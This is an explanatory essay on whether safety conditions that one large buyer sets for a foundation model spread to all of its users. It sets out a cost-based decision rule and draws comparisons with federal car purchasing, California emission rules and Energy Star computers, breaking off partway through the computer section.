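# Do safety requirements set by one large customer spread to every user of a foundation model?

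## When a vendor ships one version and when it ships several

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and then uses in many products. The same model may answer a student's questions, write code for a bank and summarise documents for a ministry. A large customer, such as a national government, can make safety properties a condition of purchase. It might ask that the model refuse certain tasks, that the vendor keep records of use, or that outside experts test the system before officials rely on it. Such a condition is a procurement requirement, which a buyer sets for its own purchases and which binds only the vendors who want the contract.

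The vendor can then change the product it sells to everyone, build a variant (a different version offered only to some customers or in some places), or decline the contract. If it changes the general product, the requirement spreads to people the buyer didn't write it for. A government can alter the models the general public uses without passing a law if its purchase conditions usually spread this way, but if vendors usually build variants, the conditions protect only the government's own staff.

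Cost decides much of this, and the cost depends on which part of the product has to change.

### The layers of an AI product

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. Developers gather and clean very large amounts of text, images and sound, then train on this material to set the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pretraining run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some safety requirements have to be met at this stage. For example, a buyer might want a model that was never trained on instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and developers can filter such material out of the training data. But to do that for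 one buyer alone, the vendor would have to pretrain a second model and repeat every later stage on it.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalise others. According to the same review, this stage takes a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour. For a single customer, a vendor can copy the pretrained model and post-train the copy. The copy then has different weights, which makes it a different model, but the vendor has paid for the expensive pretraining only once.

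Post-training can change a model a good deal. SemiAnalysis, an industry research newsletter, reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its performance gains came from post-training alone. This also suggests that post-training is no longer a small expense. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning (the reward-and-penalty method) gets 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15 to 35% for pretraining, so the same amount of computation costs more in reinforcement learning. A light round of extra training for one customer is cheap, but redoing all of a flagship model's post-training for that customer would cost much more.

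Training a model to follow one customer's rule can also change behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, says that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Training Claude to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If this is right, a vendor that trains in a rule for one customer needs to test well beyond that rule, whether it ships the model to that customer alone or to everyone.

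The remaining layers don't change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the vendor or the customer gives the model before the user writes anything. Changing it for one customer only requires editing text and doesn't affect other customers. Askell and colleagues describe how businesses that build on Claude can use a system prompt to restrict its default behaviour, or to loosen some defaults within Anthropic's usage policies. For example, an airline can tell the model not to discuss the weather, so that nobody mistakes its answer for a forecast of delays. However, a system prompt works only as far as the model follows it.

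A classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block either. Vendors can run a stricter or looser one for a particular account. Building a new classifier takes data and testing, and running it adds a little to the cost of each request, but the underlying model again stays the same. Terms of use are cheaper still to vary, since this takes only legal work and a signature, plus some monitoring if the vendor intends to enforce them. Finally, vendors can vary the hosting, meaning whose computers run the model. Claude is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Public bodies often want a government cloud, which is a set of data centres and services that a provider keeps apart from its commercial ones. Meeting a requirement about where data is stored, or which employees can see it, may take a lot of building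 work there but no change to the model.

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, including trained refusals, system prompts, classifiers, monitoring and terms of use. Developers deliberately combine them. An earlier update in Bengio's series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes this strategy as defence in depth, in which several safeguards at different stages limit the damage when one fails. A vendor can therefore try to meet a buyer's requirement, such as "The system must not explain how to make a nerve agent", through the training data, trained refusals, a system prompt or a classifier. Unless the contract names the layer, the vendor can choose the cheapest one that passes the buyer's test, and the cheapest layers are also the easiest to restrict to a single customer.

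### What Bradford found in trade

Legal scholars had studied much the same choice in other goods. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave it a name in *The Brussels Effect* (2012): European Union rules end up governing products and business practices far outside Europe, without a treaty and without threats, because companies find it simpler to follow one strict standard everywhere. (When other governments afterwards copy the rule into their own law, she speaks of a *de jure* effect; the companies' own behaviour is the *de facto* one, and the one that matters here.)

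*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the argument, sets out five conditions. The jurisdiction must have a large market, be able to write and enforce rules (including by shutting out sellers who ignore them), and prefer strict rules to lax ones. It must also regulate something that cannot easily leave, such as a consumer market, rather than capital, which can move to another financial centre. These four conditions explain why a foreign company obeys European rules in Europe, but not why it would obey them in Brazil. Bradford therefore adds a fifth condition, that the company's production or conduct be non-divisible, meaning that it cannot keep different standards for different markets or that doing so is not worth the money.

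Sometimes the obstacle to separate versions is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, American approval made no difference, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay apart in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical. Bradford's example is Google, which had trouble separating its European data from the rest and so adjusted its practices worldwide. She adds that engineers may later remove such difficulties. Most often the obstacle is economic. After the EU tightened its chemicals law, Dow brought all its production into line with it, and Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated their cosmetics, because separate product lines would have cost more than compliance. Some American farmers grew only the genetically modified crops that Europe had approved, because growing other kinds as well would have required separate fields, machines,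 storage and shipping containers.

The effect stops where companies can easily treat markets separately. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs and sell different releases in different places. A company pays European wages in Europe and lower ones elsewhere. Bradford writes that in such cases the EU at best gets compliance with its standard, but the standard doesn't spread globally. Sellers can also leave if adjusting is expensive and they have other markets, though she thinks few can afford to abandon a market of Europe's size.

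A foundation model combines these cases. The pretrained weights resemble the chemical plant because they have an enormous fixed cost that no vendor wants to pay twice. The system prompt and the classifier are closer to the region code because they are easier to vary between customers.

### Early and late forks

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to AI when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Their main contribution, for present purposes, is to replace the question of whether production is divisible with a comparison of profits. Take a company that has already built a version that satisfies EU rules. Let A be what it would earn outside the EU by selling that version there too, after the running costs of compliance. Let B be what it would earn there from a non-compliant version. Keeping the non-compliant version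 alive costs extra: call K the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with a separate product, and D the cost of duplicated development. The company sells the compliant version everywhere if

A > B − K − D.

The fixed cost of complying with EU rules does not appear, because the company has paid it either way.

D is the term that varies most in AI, and it depends on where in the production process the two versions diverge, a point Siegmann and Anderljung call the fork. A rule that demands more representative training data, or robustness in unfamiliar situations, may force an early fork, with new data and a new training run. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine forces only a late fork, since the developer just adds a line of text on the screen. They mention Tesla, which cut back its driver-assistance functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere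 unchanged. They thought some foundation models would see a Brussels effect, depending partly on whether compliance required changes to pretraining, and they regarded it as largely an empirical question how far developers could comply through later training or output filters. OpenAI's 18 months of progress on a single base model suggests that late forks can change a model's capabilities more than was obvious in 2022. It is less clear whether they can change safety properties as much, since a model trained to refuse a question may still have the answer in its weights.

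Their analysis includes several smaller factors that affect how many versions a vendor ships. Some compliance work grows with the number of customers. They cite an estimate that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and a vendor that must use human reviewers for one customer will not offer them to others who have not asked. A company that already runs separate versions also has less to lose by adding another difference. Anthropic is partly in this position, since Askell and colleagues note that their document covers the general-access Claude models and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Other factors favour a single version. Customers may resent a double standard, or they may see compliance as a sign of quality and pay more for it.

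*The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a Brookings analysis, is more sceptical about spread. It argues that factories standardise because a second conveyor belt is expensive, whereas code is much more flexible. LinkedIn's systems for recommending jobs and candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe is hard to confine there. But a contractor that builds résumé-screening models for different employers and languages already makes separate models, so it can follow the European rules for the European ones only. This objection is strong for anything a vendor does after training, but much weaker for pretraining, where a second copy is expensive because of the computing, not the code.

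### Why a purchase condition is weaker than a law

All of this theory concerns regulation, which legally binds everyone who sells in a territory, whoever the buyer is. A procurement requirement puts less pressure on vendors. A company that dislikes an EU rule can escape it only by giving up some 450 million consumers, who won't move abroad to get a different product. A vendor that refuses a ministry's purchase condition loses only the ministry as a customer and can still sell to every household and business in the same country. Rivals that never wanted the contract don't have to change anything.

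A separate version is also easier to build for a buyer than for a territory. To keep a European version in Europe, a company has to work out who is European, usually from internet addresses or app stores, and it risks getting this wrong. Siegmann and Anderljung expect the cost of doing this to be low. With a procurement contract there is almost no such cost, because the buyer is already identified, has an account and often has its own hosting. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected the AI Act's rules on government uses of AI to spread little, because suppliers in those markets tend to be regional, except where the suppliers are global companies. The makers of foundation models are mostly global companies, so this barrier to spread is lower for their models than for, say, software that manages a city's benefit claims.

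*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the US government is choosing which vendors help build the systems it will depend on, and on what terms, rather than regulating AI from outside. If a dispute with one department can lose a vendor the business of many others, or worry its private customers, the contract is worth more to the vendor than its price. The vendor is then more likely to comply in some form, but it has no new reason to change the product for everyone, because a separate version for the government is no more expensive than before.

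### A decision rule

The argument so far comes down to three amounts of money. Let F be the cost of building and maintaining a variant. Let L be the loss from applying the requirement to all other customers: sales that go elsewhere, lower prices, extra running costs. Let W be what the contract is worth to the vendor, before either of those costs. Then:

- The requirement spreads if L is less than F and W is greater than L.
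- A variant appears if F is less than L and W is greater than F.
- Otherwise the vendor declines.

This is Siegmann and Anderljung's condition rearranged, with "all other customers" in place of "outside the EU". L is B − A, and F is K + D. The comparison with W covers the decision to leave, which they treat as a separate, earlier step. The vendor finds the cheaper of two ways to comply and takes the contract if the contract covers the cost.

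Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose a requirement would cost the vendor $50 million in business with its other customers. A separate system prompt for the buyer costs $0.5 million to write, test and keep up to date, separate post-training costs $10 million, and a separate pretraining run costs $500 million. The table gives the outcome for contracts of three sizes.

| Layer that must change | F | L | Contract worth $5 million | Contract worth $30 million | Contract worth $200 million |
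|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | $0.5 million | $50 million | Variant | Variant | Variant |
| Post-training | $10 million | $50 million | Vendor declines | Variant | Variant |
| Pretraining | $500 million | $50 million | Vendor declines | Vendor declines | Requirement spreads |

A requirement spreads to every user only if it involves changes to pretraining and the contract is worth more than $50 million. In the other two rows, a larger contract does not make the requirement spread. A buyer who offered a billion dollars for a change to the system prompt would still get a variant, because the vendor could take the money without imposing the change on its other customers.

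In the pretraining row, putting the change into everyone's model costs the vendor $50 million only if the vendor can include it in a run it had already planned. If the buyer wants the change in the current model, the vendor must pay for a new run whether it changes everyone's model or only the buyer's, and the $200 million contract no longer covers the cost. A requirement is therefore much more likely to be met if the buyer sets it early in the planning of the next model than after that model's release.

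L matters as much as F. If the other customers hardly mind the requirement and L is only $0.2 million, the requirement spreads even where a system prompt could have met it, because maintaining two versions would cost more than L. The notice that a chatbot is a machine is a real example, and analysts disagree about it. Brookings expects websites to show the notice worldwide, since it is trivial to add and hardly worth a separate European chatbot. Siegmann and Anderljung find this plausible mainly if customers come to see disclosure as a mark of trustworthiness. When both costs are close to zero, small differences in preference decide the result. L can even be negative if other customers would have paid for the change, such as better protection against hackers. The vendor then gains by giving it to everyone, and the large buyer only makes that happen sooner.

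F is a recurring expense. A vendor that replaces its model several times a year has to repeat the separate post-training and testing for each release, or leave the buyer on an old model. But several buyers with the same demand can share one variant, which raises the combined value of their contracts without raising F much. Joint purchasing therefore makes the vendor less likely to walk away. It has less effect on whether the requirement spreads to other users, although each customer who joins the group is one fewer whose displeasure counts towards L.

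The rule applies whether or not the change is an improvement. If a buyer asks for fewer refusals instead of more, the calculation is the same, except that L includes the misuse, lawsuits and bad press that might follow if the public got the looser model. The rule also assumes that vendors decide based on profit and have good estimates of L and F, but some will turn down money on principle or accept a bad deal for the sake of a relationship.

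### Requirements on the company, and knowledge that travels

Requirements can also spread in two ways that this arithmetic doesn't cover. The first is when a requirement applies to the vendor as an organisation. A buyer can ask that the company employ a safety team, submit to an audit, or have its board review the risks of new models. A vendor usually has one safety team and one board for all its products, so it has little to split into separate versions. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that companies would apply a risk management system worldwide once EU law had made them set one up, because most of the cost might be fixed. They cite a study for the European Commission which estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and about €71,400 a year after that, which is very little compared with the price of a frontier model.

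The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains commitments of this type. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Its standards include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In early December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord is not a condition of purchase, and a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes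 it as nonbinding. But a government could write the same items into its contracts, and a vendor would find it hard to have its board review risks for only one customer.

Although it is hard to confine an audit to one customer, a contract can do so by limiting the audit to the servers that hold the buyer's data. A safety team can push for safer models, but the company may not follow its advice. Requiring an audit or a safety team changes the company's internal work, and whether any user receives a different product depends on what the company does with the findings.

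Safety requirements can also spread through what a developer learns from testing. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Officials want to understand the security implications before the models reach the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If a government tester finds a way around a model's refusals, the developer learns of a flaw in the product it is about to sell to everybody, and fixing it once in the shared model may be simplest. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that liability law could also encourage a shared fix, because a company that has discovered a fault in its European product may have trouble telling an American court that it had no reason to suspect the same fault in its American one. They note that this could backfire if companies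 keep their products and risk teams separate so that a finding about one product does not apply to the other.

Disclosure spreads in a similar way, since a document written for one buyer can be shown to the next with little extra work. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies in the United States, has a standard form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that completing it has become an initial requirement for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its member agencies. Earlier research found that governments consistently lacked basic information about the AI systems they were using, such as what data had gone into them, and the form addresses that gap. It is unclear how much the answers help, because few researchers have examined how vendors fill in the form, and vendors have a strong incentive to use open-ended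 questions from potential customers to promote their products.

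## Cars: federal fleet safety features and California emission rules

American car makers have had to meet requirements from both a large customer and a regulator. In 1964 Congress ordered federal agencies to buy only cars with certain safety devices, a simple procurement requirement. In the same decade California began to limit exhaust emissions from all new cars sold in the state. Each time, the companies had to decide whether to build all their cars to the new standard or make a separate version for the government or for California.

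### The purchasing law of 1964

Weingroff recounts in *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* that the House approved Congressman Kenneth Roberts' bill in 1959 and again in 1962, but the Senate did not. Roberts got it passed into law in 1964 by making a deal with a Senate chairman who wanted support for a bill on medical care for commercial fishermen.

The resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964), barred the federal government from buying a passenger vehicle unless it had whatever "reasonable passenger safety devices" the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, chose to require. The law covered all three branches of government and exempted vehicles for combat and field training. GSA had one year to publish its standards. The ban would begin one year and ninety days after publication, and every later change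 to the standards carried the same delay, so car makers had more than a full model year to prepare.

GSA published its first list on June 30, 1965, with seventeen items for 1967 models. Some would protect people in a crash: anchorages for seat belts, padded dashboards and visors, recessed instruments, an impact-absorbing steering wheel and column, safer door latches, firmly anchored seats and safety glass. Others would help drivers avoid a crash, such as a dual braking system, four-way flashers, backup lights, an outside mirror, better wipers, reduced glare, tyres with safety rims and a standard order of gear positions. GSA also asked for standard bumper heights and exhaust controls.

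Few of these features were new. GSA had been able to write purchase specifications since 1949, but Weingroff notes that it had used that power only for accessories the makers already sold. Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry in November 1965, thought the new list was little better. By his account, people inside GSA expected to toughen the January 1965 draft, but the agency let company engineers comment until the text went to the printers, and the final version mostly endorsed existing options. Nader was not neutral, but the history of the individual features largely supports his account.

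### Which features reached every car

The table follows four of the items. The dates for brakes and steering columns come from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now writes the national rules. Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1963) reported the state of belt anchorages, and Time's *Autos* covered General Motors' decision on padding.

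| Item on GSA's 1965 list | Before the list | Cars sold to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt anchorages | On all cars since the 1962 models | No change needed |
| Padded dashboard and visors | Optional on most General Motors models | Standard on all General Motors cars from the 1966 models |
| Dual brakes | On 7% of 1964 and 1965 cars | On most cars from the 1967 models |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | In development | On all 1967 General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors cars built in the US or Canada, and on all 1968 cars |

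The brakes and steering columns changed most, in the year GSA's list took effect. A dual braking system has two separate hydraulic circuits, so if one leaks, the other still works. The older steering column was a rigid pole that a frontal crash could push into the driver's chest, while the new one telescoped and absorbed the blow.

Both the new steering column and dual brakes made cars safer. Kahane compared deaths in 1966 cars, before the new column, with deaths in 1968 cars, which had it. In frontal crashes, driver deaths fell by 13% relative to deaths among passengers, who rarely hit the steering wheel. They fell by 11% relative to driver deaths in side and rear crashes, where the column matters little. Averaging the two, he estimated that the column prevented about 12% of driver deaths in frontal crashes, which would save 1,300 lives a year once every car on the road had it. He estimated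 that dual brakes prevented 0.7% of fatal crashes involving cars, which would save 260 lives a year.

### A small customer

The government's share of the market was tiny. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, describes a federal order for 3,177 sedans at about $4.5 million. Americans bought more than nine million new cars that year, so the order was roughly one car in 3,000. Thirty orders of that size would have been about 1% of sales.

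The order was also unattractive. The law capped what the government could pay for a sedan at $1,500, a limit set ten years earlier, while the mid-sized cars it wanted generally cost dealers more than $1,900. GSA usually received three or four bids, but this time only American Motors bid. Senator Abraham Ribicoff suspected General Motors, Ford and Chrysler of an unannounced boycott. Walberg, an indignant defender of the industry, blamed the government for adding safety features and refusing to pay for them. Either way, the three biggest makers were by then fitting the features to all their cars while passing up a federal contract, so they cannot have kept the features in order to sell to the government.

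This wish probably did not put them there either. Many of GSA's items were already options, and a factory that added backup lights for customers who ordered them could add them just as easily for a federal agency. A variant therefore cost almost nothing, and under the decision rule we would expect fully equipped government cars and unchanged cars for everybody else. The steering column is a harder case, because it is part of the car's structure and a maker would not want to engineer two. But General Motors and others were developing energy-absorbing columns before GSA asked for them. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) counts more than eight years of company research on these columns by the time a national standard came up.

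### Waiting for a law

The rival explanation is that car makers added safety features because they expected regulation. That expectation predated the purchasing law. Bunch and Kubacki report that Robert McNamara, then a senior manager at Ford, argued in the 1950s that the government might intervene if the industry did nothing about accidents. By early 1963, five states required seat belts, and the manufacturers' association was considering a Ford proposal to put belts in all new cars. Some of Ford's rivals thought the company wanted to offset bad publicity from its racing programme. When General Motors made six optional safety features standard on its 1966 cars, Time attributed the decision to pressure from Congress.

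Ribicoff's Senate hearings on traffic safety ran from March 1965 to March 1966, and Nader's book came out partway through them. President Johnson signed the national safety act on September 9, 1966. The General Services Administration's (GSA) list of required features, *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), took effect nineteen days later, on September 28, so the purchasing requirement was hardly ever the only federal demand on the industry. Carmakers had settled the design of their 1967 models before either date, but with GSA's list already in print and the Senate hearings under way. Time's *Autos* reported that dual brakes, collapsible columns, flashers and extra padding were standard on almost all the new models, and said that Detroit was trying to get ahead of the government.

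Federal purchasing standards and national safety rules arrived together, so dates alone cannot separate their effects. Light trucks offer a rough test, because GSA's 1965 standards covered trucks of up to 10,000 pounds while the first national steering-column rules covered only cars. If federal purchasing had been enough, trucks should have received the new columns at about the same time as cars. Kahane dates the columns to 1970 in the Volkswagen bus and to 1973 in all Jeep and General Motors light trucks. Some makers waited until September 1981, when the national rules were extended to trucks. The test is imperfect because GSA may not have applied every item to every kind of vehicle, and some vans had nearly vertical columns that were hard to redesign.

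By contrast, Kahane thinks dual brakes probably reached light trucks at about the same time as cars, although the national brake standard didn't apply to trucks until 1983. Trucks and cars used similar hydraulic parts, so a company that had changed the part for cars had little reason to keep making the old one for trucks. A feature could therefore spread without a legal requirement when making a second version was more trouble than it was worth. But it seems unlikely that a customer with perhaps 1% of the market would have prompted the change without the prospect of a law.

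### The purchasing list as a draft of the law

GSA's standards had a clearer effect on the text of the national rules. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-563* (1966) called for safety standards that would bind every new car, with the first due by January 31, 1967, less than five months after the signing. It also directed that they be "based upon existing safety standards", and GSA already had a set.

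*Looking Ahead to Safety Action*, in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, had predicted that GSA's stepped-up requirements would become minimum requirements and a base for legislative proposals. A July 1966 newspaper item, *Safety Legislation*, listed 26 provisions expected to form the basis of the new law. Many of them match GSA's list, including the standard bumper heights and the order of the gears.

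Bunch and Kubacki traced each of the original national standards for passenger cars to its source. Of the 22 they list, 16 came wholly or partly from GSA. The others drew on engineering societies, a Commerce Department regulation or existing industry practice, and one, on wheel nuts and discs, had no supporting research. They describe the steering-column standard as a rewrite of GSA's. The agency had also asked the manufacturers for a list, and the companies sent recommendations they could meet with existing technology and factories.

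The drawback of this route was that the law required little that the industry did not already know how to build. If Nader was right that GSA had let the industry soften its list, the national rules were softened too. The industry liked nearly all of the first standards, and most of the required equipment was already in its cars. (Bunch and Kubacki's study takes its ratings of industry opinion from an insider, Arch Doty, who had followed safety rules for the manufacturers' association until 1977.) The law did make existing good practice universal and stopped any maker from dropping it later.

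GSA lost its lead once national standards were in force. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970) examined how the two agencies shared the work. The Board wanted GSA to "again undertake" advanced standards, stricter than the national ones, so that the regulator could learn from the government's fleet before tightening the national standards.

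### Five thousand airbags

In the 1980s the US General Services Administration asked for 5,000 compact sedans with an airbag for the driver. General Motors opposed the specification. Ford was the only company to bid, and it supplied the 1985 Tempo, an ordinary family car.

Unusually, NHTSA paid to equip the cars with airbags, as Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Transportation, said at the delivery ceremony (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985). Ford therefore didn't have to recover that cost from other customers. Dole hoped the programme would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted one, lead private companies to buy similar fleets, and produce data from real crashes. A review by Congress' auditors, the GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), had already found that NHTSA could lawfully run the project as research and could encourage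 fleet owners to order such cars.

The airbag was not new. In 1974 General Motors had asked NHTSA to exempt some cars from the steering-column standard, because putting an airbag in the wheel required a redesign that made the standard hard to meet. NHTSA agreed in 1975. The standard, which had begun as a purchasing specification, had become an obstacle to the next safety device. *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a technical paper about the Ford Tempo and its twin, the Mercury Topaz, explains that several key components of Ford's system came from a 1981 experimental programme and that engineers had to adapt them to a smaller production car. The order gave Ford and its parts suppliers a reason to move from an experiment to a car that customers could order.

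Ford also offered the system to commercial fleets, and several insurance companies bought Tempos. The airbag Tempo was still a variant, now shared by a handful of large customers. The federal orders stayed small. NHTSA later counted 300 airbag Tempos for the Defense Department and another 1,500 of the 1987 model for GSA. Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987) reports that the last order cost $12 million, or $8,000 for each complete car. Altogether the government bought 6,800, while Americans were buying more than ten million new cars a year.

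The crash record was more useful than the sales. NHTSA pooled the Tempos' records with those of police cars, 539 of which had been retrofitted with airbags. It counted 167 crashes in which an airbag inflated and knew of none in which one failed to inflate as designed. Two airbags inflated without a crash, but no one was hurt. Any manufacturer, insurer or regulator could use this evidence, even if it had no part in the order.

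On July 11, 1984, seven months before the ceremony, Dole had signed an order requiring driver airbags or automatic seat belts in all vehicles by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Automatic belts, which move into place without the driver fastening them, satisfied the rule, so a company could comply without installing a single airbag. The Tempo order could help persuade companies to choose airbags by showing that they worked in an inexpensive car, but it could not force any company to do so.

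Chrysler, which had not bid, soon went further than Ford. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reports that the company was making driver-side airbags standard on six car lines as the federal deadline for the 1990 models approached. In 1991 Congress ended the option of using automatic belts instead and required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 models. GSA's order showed that a manufacturer could supply airbags and that they worked, but competition and then the law brought them to everyone.

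### California cars and 49-state cars

About one in ten new cars in the United States is sold in California, and a carmaker that doesn't meet the state's emission rules can't sell there. Yet for decades, carmakers met those rules by building a separate version of their cars for California.

California set its first exhaust limits for 1966 models, two years before national limits began. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, because carmakers feared having to meet fifty different rules. It made an exception for California, which had severe smog and already had its own limits. The state can apply for a waiver, which the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant unless it finds one of a few grounds for refusal in the Clean Air Act. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly and gave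 carmakers at least two years' notice. A 1990 amendment barred those states from doing anything that would force companies to build a "third vehicle" in addition to the California and federal versions.

Carmakers sold "California cars", with different engine settings or additional emission equipment, and "49-state cars" for the rest of the country. They sometimes left an engine out of the Californian range. The versions diverged late, sharing a body, a factory and most of the engine, and the cheaper equipment saved money on every car sold outside California. Companies also had little trouble keeping the versions apart, because every new car has to be registered in a particular state.

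The Tempo went through this process too. In August 1984 the California Air Resources Board's *Executive Order No. A-10-286* (1984) certified the 1985 Tempo and Topaz under California's own emission regulations. Ford therefore had to satisfy a second regulator before it could sell this ordinary sedan in the state, although the separate certificate does not prove that the cars differed. In the same months, Ford was preparing a special Tempo for the federal fleet.

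### Vogel's California effect

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995) to describe how a large, rich jurisdiction with strict environmental rules can lead its trading partners to tighten theirs. Producers that have already paid to meet the strict rules have less reason to resist the same rules elsewhere, and may even favour them because their competitors would then have to catch up. Vogel pointed to German car makers, which had already built cleaner cars for the American market and supported stricter limits in Europe. In the United States, Congress raised the national standards towards California's in 1990 and again left the state free to set stricter ones.

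Much of the spread among American cars came from governments copying California's rules, which Bradford calls *de jure* spread. Manufacturers kept making cars that didn't meet those rules for as long as they could legally sell them elsewhere.

In the 1990s that market began to shrink. New York and Massachusetts adopted California's low-emission programme, and in 1994 a group of northeastern states asked the EPA to require it throughout their region. The agency agreed, but a federal appeals court overturned its decision in 1997. By then the industry had offered to sell cars nationwide that were cleaner than the EPA could yet require under the Clean Air Act, if the northeastern states held off from adopting California's programme, which included quotas for electric cars. The resulting National Low Emission Vehicle programme came into force in 1998. It applied to the participating northeastern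 states from the 1999 models and to the rest of the country outside California from the 2001 models. New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont kept California's rules.

Each state that copied California made the 49-state car less worthwhile to produce, because carmakers had to spread its cost over fewer buyers and manage deliveries to neighbouring states with different rules. But rather than sell everyone the California car, carmakers offered a compromise between the federal and California standards in exchange for relief from the part of the rules they disliked most.

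### One national car, for some makers

Limits on greenhouse gases made it more expensive to keep two versions of a car. An engineer can reduce smog-forming pollution with a better catalyst, but cutting carbon dioxide means burning less fuel, which affects the car's engine, weight and shape. California adopted greenhouse gas limits in the 2000s. In 2009 the Obama administration, the state and the major manufacturers settled on national limits, and California agreed to accept cars that met them, which gave manufacturers a single set of requirements for the whole country.

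The arrangement broke down when the first Trump administration set out to weaken the federal limits. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced an agreement with California to improve their fleets' greenhouse gas emissions nationwide by about 3.7% a year through the 2026 models. Volvo joined later, and the companies signed binding agreements in August 2020. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the administration in court when it revoked California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

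These companies built similar products for the same market, so engineering costs alone cannot explain the split. They also had to guess which rules would outlast the next election. A car takes years to develop, and a company that relaxed its plans in 2019 might have needed the stricter design again by 2022, when the Biden administration restored the waiver. The companies that signed gave up some freedom in return for a schedule they could plan around. For them, the strict version spread across the country because their contract with California covered every state, which California's regulations could not require.

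California's next programme, Advanced Clean Cars II, regulates the mix of new cars sold in the state. Electric, hydrogen and plug-in hybrid cars must make up a rising share of each company's sales there, from 35% of 2026 models to 100% by 2035. A manufacturer can sell the same models in every state and send more of its electric cars to California. Development costs give it a reason to look for buyers of those cars in other states, but it doesn't have to stop selling petrol cars in Texas.

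The EPA granted a waiver for the programme in December 2024. On June 12, 2025, President Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking it and the waivers for two sets of truck rules. Congress used a law for overturning recent federal regulations, although its own auditors and the Senate's parliamentarian had advised that the law did not cover the waivers. California and ten other states sued the same day. In September 2025 the state's Air Resources Board adopted emergency rules that let carmakers certify cars under its older standards, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed the federal greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles. The agreements that Ford and the others signed in 2020 expire with the 2026 models.

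## Office computers: energy use, secure Windows settings and encryption

Office computers in the early 1990s are a cleaner test than cars of what purchasing can do alone. The federal government bought perhaps one new car in a hundred, and carmakers could see that a safety law was likely to follow its purchasing requirements. Its share of computer purchases was larger, at 5 to 10%, according to an estimate by Scott Thigpen, who directed the Energy Star labelling programmes at the EPA, reported in the trade publication BuildingGreen. The EPA had no legal power to limit the energy use of office machines, so manufacturers did not have to fear regulation.

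### Sleep mode on every desktop

Many people left their desktop computers on when they weren't using them. EPA (1992) estimated that 30 to 40% of the 30 to 35 million personal computers in the US ran through nights and weekends. Laptops already went to sleep when idle to save battery power. Desktop makers could have added the same feature but saw no demand for it. According to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012), one large manufacturer considered adding it until its marketing department advised against it.

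The EPA launched Energy Star, a voluntary label, in June 1992. To carry the logo, a computer or monitor had to be able to drop to 30 watts or less, about 70% below normal use, after a period of inactivity. Eight manufacturers, including Apple, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, signed up on the first day. Together, the eight had 35% of American sales of personal computers and workstations. They agreed to introduce machines that could power down, but did not promise to convert everything they sold.

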